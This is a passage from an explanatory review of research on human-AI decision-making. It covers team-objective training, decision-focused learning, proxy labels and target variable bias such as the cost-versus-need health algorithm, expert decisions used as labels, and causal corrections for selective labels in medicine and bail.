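Training the model cannot change the first part, so minimising the team's loss is the same as ordinary supervised learning with a weight of 1 − F(s) on each case. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a case where the person is 90% confident gets a weight of 0.1, and a case where they are 60% confident gets 0.4. The developer can keep the usual labels and training software, and needs only an estimate of people's confidence on each case.

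This method has been more successful than direct training on expected utility. In randomised experiments with real participants, Mahmood and colleagues report that it led to significantly more accurate joint decisions than an accuracy-trained model did, mostly because of improvement on cases where people were less confident. In their simulations of a developer who assumes the wrong distribution of thresholds, the weighted model usually still beat the standard one, except in a population whose thresholds tended to be either very low or very high.

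### Agreeing with people and correcting them

In both of these response models, what the model says on one case has no effect on how the person treats the next. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, drop that assumption. They cite evidence that people lose trust in a model that contradicts them when they feel sure of themselves. In their response model, people always keep their own answer on cases where they are confident. On the others they adopt the model's answer with probability

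r = 1 − (share of the confident cases on which model and person disagree)

The error rate on the unsure cases is then r × (model's error rate) + (1 − r) × (person's error rate). Suppose a person is wrong on half of these cases. One model is wrong on 20% of them but disagrees with the person on 40% of the confident cases, so r = 0.6 and the joint error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. Another model is wrong on 25% of the unsure cases but disagrees with the person on only 10% of the confident ones, so r = 0.9 and the joint error rate is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 50% = 27.5%. The second model is less accurate on the unsure cases, but its joint error rate is lower because the person follows it more often.

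Disagreement lowers r even when the model is right. If the person is right on 90% of the cases where they are confident, a perfect model contradicts them on the other 10%, and r is 0.9. A model that copied all the person's confident answers, including the mistakes, would have r = 1. This copying is harmless within the response model, which assumes the person would not have changed those answers. In a real clinic, some doctors would reconsider a confident diagnosis if the model disagreed, so copying their mistakes could do harm.

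The best adviser under these assumptions agrees with people where they are confident and corrects them where they are unsure. These are different cases, so a flexible enough model could do both. The conflict arises when one set of parameters has to serve both goals. For logistic regression, Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that if the goals pull the parameters in opposite directions, the accuracy lost on the unsure cases for each unit of agreement gained grows without limit as the model approaches the one that agrees best.

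The proposed remedy is to train two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers, mainly on cases where people are confident. The other learns the true labels, mainly on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

The evaluation used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

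| Adviser | Accuracy of the advice | Accuracy of the joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained mainly to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained mainly to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained on the team objective | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, more confident one shown | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 9% over accuracy training is relative. The absolute gain is 6 percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%, and much of it comes from better advice. The pair's advice was almost 13 points more accurate than the standard model's, partly because Amin, Yin and Khanna stopped training each single model at roughly human accuracy to leave people something to contribute. Anyone who always followed the pair would have been right 82.6% of the time, well above the joint result. The comparison between single models better isolates the effect of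 the objective. Training on the team's result made the advice 4.9 points less accurate but the joint decisions 1.8 points more accurate.

Nobody in this evaluation received advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna simulated the joint decisions using accuracy and confidence data from a pilot study in which people labelled 500 of the images. They used agreement between annotators as a stand-in for confidence and trained a network to estimate it for the remaining images. The simulated people followed the response model that the team objective assumed. The gains therefore show how much the method would help if people behaved that way, but not whether they do.

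### What decision-focused learning adds

Operations researchers have studied the same problem with software in place of the person. A model predicts unknown quantities such as travel costs, and an optimiser picks the plan that would be best if the predictions were right. In decision-focused learning, the developer trains the predictor on the cost of the resulting plan. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the standard loss for problems with linear costs. If c is the vector of true costs, ĉ the prediction, and w*(·) the plan the optimiser chooses, then

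decision loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

This is the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the plan that perfect foresight would have chosen.

Liu uses a choice between two routes to show how a better-fitting model can lead to worse decisions. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other varies with a feature x, such as the weather. The better choice switches at about x = 1. A straight line fitted by least squares matches the cost data well but crosses 1 at about x = 4, so it picks the worse route when x is between those two values. A line with a much worse fit crosses in the right place and leads to nearly optimal choices.

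The decision loss also changes in jumps, so researchers often train on smoother surrogates. But an optimiser is much easier to include in a loss function than a person, because a developer can run it on any prediction and see exactly what it would do.

Liu notes that training on decisions can help when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A straight line fitted to a curve is an example. With linear costs, a model that correctly predicted the average cost for every x would already lead to the best possible decisions.

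The same is true of the response model in Bansal and colleagues. If the predictive model gave the true probability for every record, a rational person who was equally accurate on every case would accept its advice exactly when doing so was worthwhile, and no other model using the same records could do better. Any real gain from their team objective must therefore come from working around the predictive model's limitations. A more flexible model could remove those limitations, but it would not have helped in the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, where the predictive algorithm was already as accurate as personality type allowed.

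Training on decisions can even be worse than training for accuracy when the model is well specified. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the regret of two ways of using a statistical model to make decisions. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision. In the first method, the developer fits the model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and then optimises the decision. In the second, the developer chooses the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the same data.

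With a well-specified model and plenty of data, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n under both methods, but fitting first has the better distribution of regret, in that it is no more likely to exceed any given level. This is because maximum likelihood gives the most precise parameter estimates in large samples, while training on decisions discards information. In the route example, a trip at x = 7 would not change anyone's choice of route, but it still helps to locate the cost curve if the model gives the curve the right shape.

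When the model is misspecified, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Regret may never disappear under either method, but the regret that remains is no larger with training on decisions than with training for accuracy. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) covers the cases in between by comparing the size of the misspecification with the noise in the data.

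| Misspecification compared with noise | Method with lower regret |
|---|---|
| Mild | fit first, then optimise |
| About equal | depends on the problem |
| Severe | train on decisions |

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, likewise find that fitting first can do better when a model is nearly well specified. Noise shrinks as data accumulate, so with the same slightly wrong model, fitting first may do better on a small dataset and training on decisions may do better on a large one. This matters for human-machine systems because datasets of joint decisions are small. These results also assume that the developer knows the loss from every decision and can compute what the optimiser will choose. When a person takes the optimiser's place, the model of how that person responds adds its own errors.

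### What a wrong response model costs

We can use the Scenario1 results to calculate what people would have earned if they had ignored the confidence threshold. Accepting a right answer has a payoff of 1 and accepting a wrong one has a payoff of −1, so a person who accepted every recommendation would earn 2 × accuracy − 1.

| How people behave | Model trained for accuracy | Model trained on the team objective |
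|---|---|---|
| Solve the case when confidence is below 75% | 0.593 | 0.654 |
| Accept every recommendation | 0.716 | 0.386 |

If the response model is right, the team objective gains 0.061. If people accept everything, it loses 0.330, because they act on errors that were supposed to have no effect. Accepting everything from the accuracy-trained model beats both results in the top row. The model's stated confidence was evidently too low on many cases it got right, so people following the rule wasted effort on them. Correcting its confidence might have achieved more than changing its objective.

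The loss is much smaller when training for the team's result gives up little accuracy. On MIMIC, if people accepted every recommendation, the team would earn 0.762 with the linear model trained for accuracy and 0.754 with the one trained for the team's result. A developer who is unsure how people will respond can therefore reduce the possible loss by limiting how much accuracy training may give up.

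Plausible models of how people respond to advice can also lead to opposite designs. In Amin, Yin and Khanna's model, advice that agrees with a confident person builds trust. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) assumes instead that people start to tune out advice they didn't need. In its main simulation, each piece of correct advice on a case the person would have got right anyway cuts the chance that they follow the next piece by 30%, so the best policy is to withhold advice on familiar cases. In one run of 100 decisions, simulated people were right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In the paper's wider set of simulations, well-timed advice beat constant advice by only 3 points at the same settings. Steyvers and Mayer did not test their assumptions on people either. A developer would have to choose whether to show or withhold agreeing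 advice on easy cases, and the wrong choice would make people less likely to rely on advice in hard cases.

The weight people give to advice can reverse a design decision. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds this weight to the problem of double-counted evidence. Let b be the weight a person gives the model's evidence, with b = 1 for full weight. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, advice from a weak model does harm once the person already has more than 1 − b/2 of the model's evidence. At b = 1, this threshold is one half, the limit that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues found.

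Kong and colleagues estimated b at only 0.285, using data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. At that weight, the limit on overlap is about 86%. So if a person already had 70% of a weak model's evidence, a developer who assumed full weight would withhold the advice, but one who used the estimate would show it. Kong and colleagues could not clearly determine from the data how far people allow for overlap, so this response model is only partly known.

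Making people respond more like ideal reasoners is not always worthwhile either. Giving advice too little weight can partly offset the double counting, and when it does, greater trust would make decisions worse. In simulations based on the same data, the ideal level of trust added about 2.6 percentage points for users of the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing for users of the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. A designer could also compensate for low trust by changing the display. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) presents early evidence that showing more confidence than a model warrants can improve people's final decisions. The same change would worsen the decisions of people who already give the advice full weight.

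## What should the model predict when the outcome people care about is not recorded?

Even a team objective relies on recorded labels. If the label doesn't measure the outcome people care about, training on the team's result improves what the label measures instead of that outcome.

People often care about a construct, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, so analysts must infer it from something they can measure. The target variable is then only a proxy for the construct.

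| Decision | Construct | Recorded stand-in | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients get extra care | medical need | cost of care | sick people who struggle to get care cost little |
| Which calls about a child to investigate | the child's safety | removal from the home | many children at risk can get help at home |
| Whom to hire | job performance | supervisor ratings | supervisors overlook some work and favour some workers |

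Human judgments are stand-ins as well, including the preference ratings that developers collect to train AI systems.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the gap

Guerdan and colleagues separate two models that developers tend to merge. A measurement model specifies how the recorded data approximate the construct Y*, the outcome people care about. A prediction model estimates that approximation from the inputs available at decision time. A developer who trains on the recorded outcome Y has adopted the measurement model Y* = Y, often without writing it down. Developers can use held-out data to test how close the prediction Ŷ is to Y, but not how close Y is to Y*, because the dataset does not include Y*.

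Suppose a model predicts the future costs of 100 patients perfectly from their past visits. Two hospitals could produce these records:

| Patients | Past visits | Cost | Need at hospital A | Need at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | many | high | 40 high | 40 high |
| 60 | few | low | 60 low | 40 low, 20 high |

At hospital B, 20 sick patients cannot get appointments. The model predicts cost with 100% accuracy at both hospitals, but its predictions match need for 100 patients at A and only 80 at B. Both hospitals have identical records of visits and costs, so no test that uses only those records, however many there are, can show which hospital they came from.

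For yes-or-no outcomes the relationship is easy to write down. Let p be the share of cases where the prediction differs from the recorded label, and q the share where the recorded label differs from the construct. The prediction is wrong about the construct when exactly one of these mismatches occurs, because two mismatches cancel out. Therefore

|p − q| ≤ error on the construct ≤ p + q

A model that predicts the recorded label perfectly is wrong about the outcome people care about exactly as often as the label is. If the model mispredicts the label in 10% of cases, and the label is wrong about the outcome in 10%, the model could be right about the outcome every time or wrong in 20% of cases. Held-out accuracy measures only how often the model matches the label. A model that fits the label less well can predict the outcome better if it differs from the label where the label is wrong.

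Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry them. They can also train a model on one recorded outcome and check its predictions against several others that experts consider relevant. Good results on all of them make the target more credible, although every recorded outcome could leave out the same part of what people care about.

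### Five sources of target variable bias

The causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth* has separate nodes for the construct (Y*) and its stand-in (Y). The construct affects the stand-in, and a decision (D) can affect both. For example, a treatment programme can improve a patient's health while raising the cost of their care. Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to identify five sources of "target variable bias", their term for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the labels in the data.

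| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | A court wants to know who will reoffend, but its records show who was arrested again. |
| Intervention effects | A student passes because of tutoring, so the records make the student look low-risk. |
| Selective labels | A court can observe new arrests only among defendants it released. |
| Selection bias | Judges released few people from one group, so the data say little about that group. |
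| Confounding | A doctor treats patients who look frail, and frail patients also fare worse. |

Measurement error can occur in any task, even when the decision does not affect the outcome. Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding are ways that past decisions distort the target.

Guerdan and colleagues separately treat the case where a label measures one goal well but omits others that matter to the decision. Suppose a court values preventing an offence at 10 points, and two defendants each have a 30% chance of offending if released. Detaining either one would prevent the offence, for an expected gain of 3 points. If detention causes 2 points of harm to the first defendant and 4 to the second, who would lose a job, then detaining the first has a net gain of 1 point and detaining the second has a net loss of 1. A perfect risk score would be the same for both defendants,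 so the court could not use it to tell the two cases apart.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, warn that a tool built to predict a narrow outcome may also change the criteria its users apply. If call workers at a child-abuse hotline started judging calls by how likely the child was to be removed from home, the agency would mainly investigate families it was likely to separate, and it might miss children whom other kinds of support could protect.

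Most experiments on joint decisions avoid these problems by design. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people working with predictive models and found that 66 of them (92%) treated the recorded label as the true target, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. In such a study, overriding an accurate model is a mistake, but a social worker who overrides one may either distrust algorithms or be pursuing a goal that the label omits. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that separated these two explanations.

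### The algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. They had data on the algorithm's predictions and the patients' later health. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

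The programme's managers wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Estimating benefit is a causal problem, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The algorithm then predicted cost instead of need.

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same risk score were equally sick. With H for a measure of health and s for the score, an unbiased score would satisfy

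E[H | s, Black] = E[H | s, White]

At the 97th percentile of the score, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score.

The disparity arose from using the cost of care as the label. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540 a year). Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A model could predict those costs well and still rank patients badly by need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7%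 to 46.5%.

They also trained new models with different labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted total cost, 14.1% were Black. When the model instead predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% of the top 3% were Black. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, they then tested a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The inputs could stay the same because the problem was what the model had learned to predict.

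A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need. It depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them, so the count may understate need among the same patients as cost does. It also does not show who would benefit from the programme. But it is closer to need than cost is, and laboratory results were consistent with the count, with Black patients having higher average blood pressure and higher blood sugar.

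The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the disparity, much less than changing the label would have.

### How practitioners choose a target

Data scientists usually start with data that someone else collected for another purpose, whereas textbooks on measurement describe an analyst who defines a construct and then collects data to measure it. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. Each interviewee also worked through an invented case, such as predicting which students were "academically at risk".

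The interviewees weighed five criteria: validity (whether the target measures the intended construct), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and how easily the target would transfer to other institutions. They tended to be flexible about validity but strict about performance. One interviewee would proceed with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that performance is easier to hold to a standard because it can be summarized in a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

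If a target failed on one criterion, the data scientists changed it. Some swapped it for another outcome or combined several outcomes into one, while others borrowed a target from earlier work. One interviewee proposed predicting whether applicants would reach a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had used that target, but worried that this might repeat an old mistake. Another considered several targets for an essay-scoring tool and chose a single score because the more complex version was harder to maintain.

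These compromises can be reasonable. A developer of an online maths tutor decided against extra tests that would have given better labels but taken time away from lessons. The developer accepted an imperfect target because the stakes were low. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the study shows how such choices happen but not how common each one is.

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) ran an experiment to test whether fast feedback on performance affects which target people choose. The 48 participants came from science and engineering programmes, and all had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial. Each chose targets for models that would identify students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. For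 each task, participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey outcomes or join two with "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets.

The software trained a model for each target a participant tried and reported the model's sensitivity, which is the share of positive cases it found. The software also estimated each target's relevance by comparing the target's wording with the goal's. Each participant used two of the four versions of the software, so 24 people used each version.

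| Version | Recommended targets | Information shown |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | sensitivity |
| Performance first | highest sensitivity | sensitivity |
| Relevance first | most relevant | relevance in the ranking; sensitivity for a selected target |
| Both | those that no other target beat on both measures | relevance and sensitivity |

People who used the performance-first version chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen with the relevance-first or combined version. Their choices were on average 1.34 standard deviations less relevant than those made with the combined version. In the baseline version, which gave no recommendations, participants also drifted from relevant targets towards ones that scored better, ending 1.16 standard deviations below the combined version in relevance. Participants did not seem to notice, since in all four versions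 they rated their final choices as moderately relevant on average.

The software's relevance score was both part of the treatment and the main measure of success, which could exaggerate the effect. Guo and colleagues addressed this by asking participants to compare the relevance of 30 pairs of targets before making their choices. Scores based on those judgments produced the same pattern.

Choosing a more predictable target can be reasonable. A hospital that wants to predict sepsis 12 hours ahead may find a reliable warning at three hours more useful than an unreliable one at 12. Guo and colleagues selected survey outcomes for which relevance and sensitivity would conflict, and their experiment shows that visible performance scores can pull people away from the goal in that situation. Their participants were students, and professionals who understand the goal better might resist the scores'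 influence more.

Some tools help people examine the choice of target. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* presents FairTargetSim, which uses simulations to show how different target definitions affect fairness, with hiring as the example.

### Experts' decisions as labels

When no recorded outcome is good enough, past decisions may contain some of the missing information. The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year, and its workers decide which ones to investigate. The county's model predicts whether an investigation will lead to the child's removal from the home. The county chose this outcome because it is severe and depends less on individual judgment than other outcomes. But call workers also try to identify at-risk children who could remain at home with support.

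Copying all of the workers' decisions would copy their mistakes and inconsistencies. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to use decisions as labels only where the workers would agree with one another. Since only one worker handles each call, they estimate agreement indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict the worker's decision from the record.
2. Select cases where the model gives one decision a probability above 95%. If the model is calibrated, workers really do make that decision in at least 95% of such cases.
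3. Remove cases where the prediction depends mainly on one or a few workers. To find these, estimate how the prediction would change if each worker's past cases counted slightly more.
4. Use the worker's decision D as the label in the remaining cases, and the recorded outcome Y everywhere else.

The new labels are at least as close to the construct as the old ones if, among the selected cases,

P(D = Y*) ≥ P(Y = Y*)

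Nobody can check this condition from the records, because they look the same whether the workers' decisions are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose the method selects 1,000 calls, and the decision and the recorded outcome differ in 200 of them. With yes-or-no labels, one of the two must be wrong each time. If the workers are right in 150 of the 200, the switch corrects 150 labels and spoils 50, but if they are right in only 50, it spoils 150 and corrects 50.

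De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on emergency-department data, with simulated decisions by 20 triage experts. They counted a patient as needing priority if the patient would be admitted to hospital, reported severe pain or was over 65, but the recorded outcome covered only admission. A model trained on admission had an AUC of 0.796 for identifying patients who needed priority. Training on the combined labels raised this to about 0.86, even when the experts made frequent mistakes about younger patients without pain. However, the simulated experts were almost always right about the patients that the admission label missed, which is the best case for this method.

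A harder set of simulations gave the experts a bias against women.

| Simulated bias | Trained on admission | Trained on all expert decisions | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert handles nearly all women and turns them away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
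| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method filters out a bias that varies between experts or affects only some of their decisions, because those decisions are too unpredictable to become labels. When every expert makes the same mistake every time, the method uses the mistake as a label, as if it were knowledge, and the model is much worse than it would have been without the experts' labels.

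De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. The gap between women and men shifted against women by 10 to 21 percentage points in the simulations where the method still worked, and by 59 points in the one where it failed. A very large shift is therefore a warning sign, but a moderate one could reflect either bias or a correction of the old label.

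They then applied the method to 46,544 hotline referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a model. They scored the models on removal from the home and on two outcomes withheld from training: whether a social worker found the allegation substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. The model trained on the combined labels predicted removal about as well as the model trained on removal alone, and its highest-scored calls included more substantiated cases and more families offered services. This suggests that the call workers detected kinds of risk that removal does not capture.

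The evidence is weaker on shared error, because both withheld outcomes depend on the judgment of social workers, who may have the same blind spots as the people answering the phones. The outcomes also exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate. Calls involving a Black child made up a similar share of the top quarter with combined labels (50.0%) and with removal alone (48.8%), compared with 40.5% of all calls. These shares cannot show whether either model's selections were justified.

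The benefit to the joint decision also depends on who receives the advice. For experts who already know what to do in these cases, the new labels may at least stop the model from giving bad advice. Less experienced staff could gain more, for instance if a leading hospital trained the model and smaller hospitals used it. But if experts share a mistake, a model trained on their decisions will repeat it, and they may take the agreement as independent confirmation. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer an alternative: the model gives no recommendation where experts agree. This avoids false confirmation but leaves the experts' shared mistakes uncorrected.

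## How do past decisions distort the outcomes a model learns from?

Even a label that measures the right outcome can mislead a model, because past decisions may have affected that outcome. A hospital's records, for example, show how patients fared after doctors treated them or decided not to. Guerdan and colleagues' causal framework distinguishes targets that have this decision dependence from those that don't. A doctor's next decision may affect whether a patient is alive in five years, but it doesn't affect whether the patient's mole is cancerous today.

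### Risk under past practice

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and doctors treated a random half of them. Of the 50 treated patients, 10% had a bad outcome, compared with 40% of the 50 untreated patients. That makes 5 + 20 = 25 bad outcomes, so a model trained on all the records predicts a risk of 25%.

The hospital now starts treating anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. These patients fall below that threshold, so none of them is treated, and bad outcomes among the next 100 such patients rise from 25 to 40. If the model had predicted their risk without treatment, which is 40%, the hospital would have treated all 100 and only 10 would have had bad outcomes.

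The model's 25% is a correct answer to a different question. Let Y be 1 for a bad outcome and D be 1 for treatment. The model estimates E[Y | X], the risk under past practice, but the rule needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk if nobody treats the patient. The two are related by

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] + P(D = 1 | X) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, D = 1]

The last factor is the average effect of treatment on the patients who received it. Here the formula gives 40% + 0.5 × (10% − 40%) = 25%. The distortion is greatest where treatment was common and effective, so the patients whom doctors helped most can appear to have the lowest risk.

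Retraining on newer data does not solve the problem. After a year without treatment, the records would show a risk of 40%, and a model trained on that year would recommend treating everyone. With everyone treated, the next year's records would show a risk of 10%, and a model trained on those would again recommend no treatment.

### Two standard corrections

The simpler correction is to fit the model on untreated cases only:

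E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

In the example, the model would learn from 50 untreated patients, 20 of whom did badly, and predict 40%.

The other correction, inverse-propensity weighting, also uses the outcomes of untreated patients but makes them stand in for everyone. If p₀(X) is the probability that a patient with record X went untreated, each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/p₀(X), and treated patients get a weight of zero:

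E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y × 1(D = 0)/p₀(X) | X]

Here p₀ is one half, so each untreated patient counts twice, and the 20 bad outcomes become 40 out of 100.

The two methods agree for patients with identical records, but weighting matters when an analyst averages over different kinds of patient. Suppose there are 100 mild cases, 80 of them untreated, and 100 severe cases, 20 of them untreated. Without treatment, 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases would do badly, an average of 30%. But only 18 of the 100 untreated patients did badly (8 mild and 10 severe), because most of them were mild cases. Weighting the untreated mild cases by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the untreated severe cases by 1/0.2 = 5 gives 10 + 50 = 60 bad outcomes out of 200, or the correct 30%.

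The same reasoning applies to a model's average error. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use these weights to estimate how a model would perform on all patients when only some have recorded outcomes. They add another weight for a new hospital whose patient mix differs from that in the data.

Both corrections need the same assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the decision actually made, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Among patients with the same record, the decision must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, a condition called ignorability. Every kind of patient for whom the hospital wants a prediction must also have had some chance of going untreated, a condition called overlap.

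Overlap can fail gradually. If doctors treat 99% of patients with a certain record, reweighting makes each untreated patient stand in for 100, and a few unusual people can determine the estimate. If doctors treat all of them, there are no untreated patients to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that this lack of overlap is to be expected when experts base their decisions on predictions of the same outcome the model predicts. A judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous will rarely release them, so the cases that worry experts most may have almost no recorded outcomes.

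A hospital rationing treatment needs to estimate benefit as well as untreated risk, since the patients at highest risk do not always benefit most. Under the corresponding assumptions about treated patients, a model fitted on them estimates E[Y(1) | X], and the difference between this prediction and the untreated risk estimates τ(x), the average effect of treatment.

### What the doctor could see

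Ignorability fails when doctors act on private information, U, that also predicts the outcome. Suppose half of the 100 patients look frail at the bedside, but their records don't show it. Without treatment, 60% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones would do badly. Treatment cuts both risks by three quarters, to 15% and 5%. The averages are therefore 40% without treatment and 10% with it, as before, but this time the doctors treat only the frail patients.

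| Whom doctors treated | Recorded risk, all patients | Recorded risk, untreated patients | True risk without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, at random | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| The frail half | 17.5% | 20% | 40% |

Fitting on untreated cases now gives 20%, because all of those patients are robust. Weighting also gives 20%. Doctors left half the patients untreated, so each of the 10 bad outcomes counts twice, making 20 out of 100. With either method, the rule that treats above 30% would withhold treatment from everyone, including the frail patients whom the doctors were right to treat.

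The error can also go the other way. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who seemed too ill to benefit, the untreated group would be sicker than average and the corrected model would overstate the risk. People other than the decision-maker can cause the same problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of loan applicants, who probably use private information to decide whether to accept a lender's terms.

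Ulichney and Coston note that ignorability cannot be tested directly from the data, whereas overlap can be tested in part. An analyst who doubts ignorability can report a range instead of a single number. In the frail-patient example, 10 of the 50 untreated patients did badly. Anywhere from 0 to 50 of the 50 treated patients might have done badly without treatment, so the untreated risk for the whole group lies between 10% and 60%. If treatment never makes anyone worse, the treated patients who did badly would also have done badly without it, and the lower limit rises to 17.5%. The range contains both the true value of 40% and the 30% threshold, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether to treat.

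*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* similarly shows that if human decision-makers saw more than the record contains, the data generally determine only a range of possible results for comparisons between them and algorithms. To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume that there is overlap and that outcomes are missing at random given the record.

### Bail and missing outcomes

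In the treatment examples, every patient has a recorded outcome under the decision they received, but with selective labels, one of the decisions produces no useful outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Recording jailed defendants as having caused no trouble would make the most dangerous people look safe, and leaving them out means training only on people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

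Judges may also act on information that the model lacks. If they know which teenagers belong to gangs and release only the others, a model trained on the released teenagers will underestimate the risk of jailed teenagers with the same record. Releasing everyone for a while would supply the missing outcomes, but no court could do that. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder, because the available data come from the decision process the new system is meant to improve.

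Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which they call contraction, relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It works well when courts assign cases more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose two judges each handle 100 defendants:

1. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return.
2. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return.
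3. A model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the 10 with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them.
4. If 8 of those 10 had failed to return, 80 defendants remain, of whom 10 failed to return.

The release rate now matches the strict judge's, with 10 failures instead of 14. The analyst does not have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because all 80 were released. Private information does not bias the comparison either, if the two judges had comparable cases.

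However, the 10 failures depend on both the lenient judge's decisions and the model's. The judge had already jailed 10 people, perhaps using information from the courtroom, and the model only chose among the rest. Contraction therefore does not show how the model would perform if it decided all 100 cases. It also cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

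Kleinberg and colleagues used the same differences in leniency in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In one policy simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. This partly answers the objection that judges care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

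Those percentages depend on stronger assumptions than contraction does. Keeping the jailing rate constant while changing who goes to jail means releasing some people whom judges jailed, so researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. The evidence is stronger that an algorithm can choose additional defendants to jail better than strict judges do, because the outcomes for those defendants are on record.

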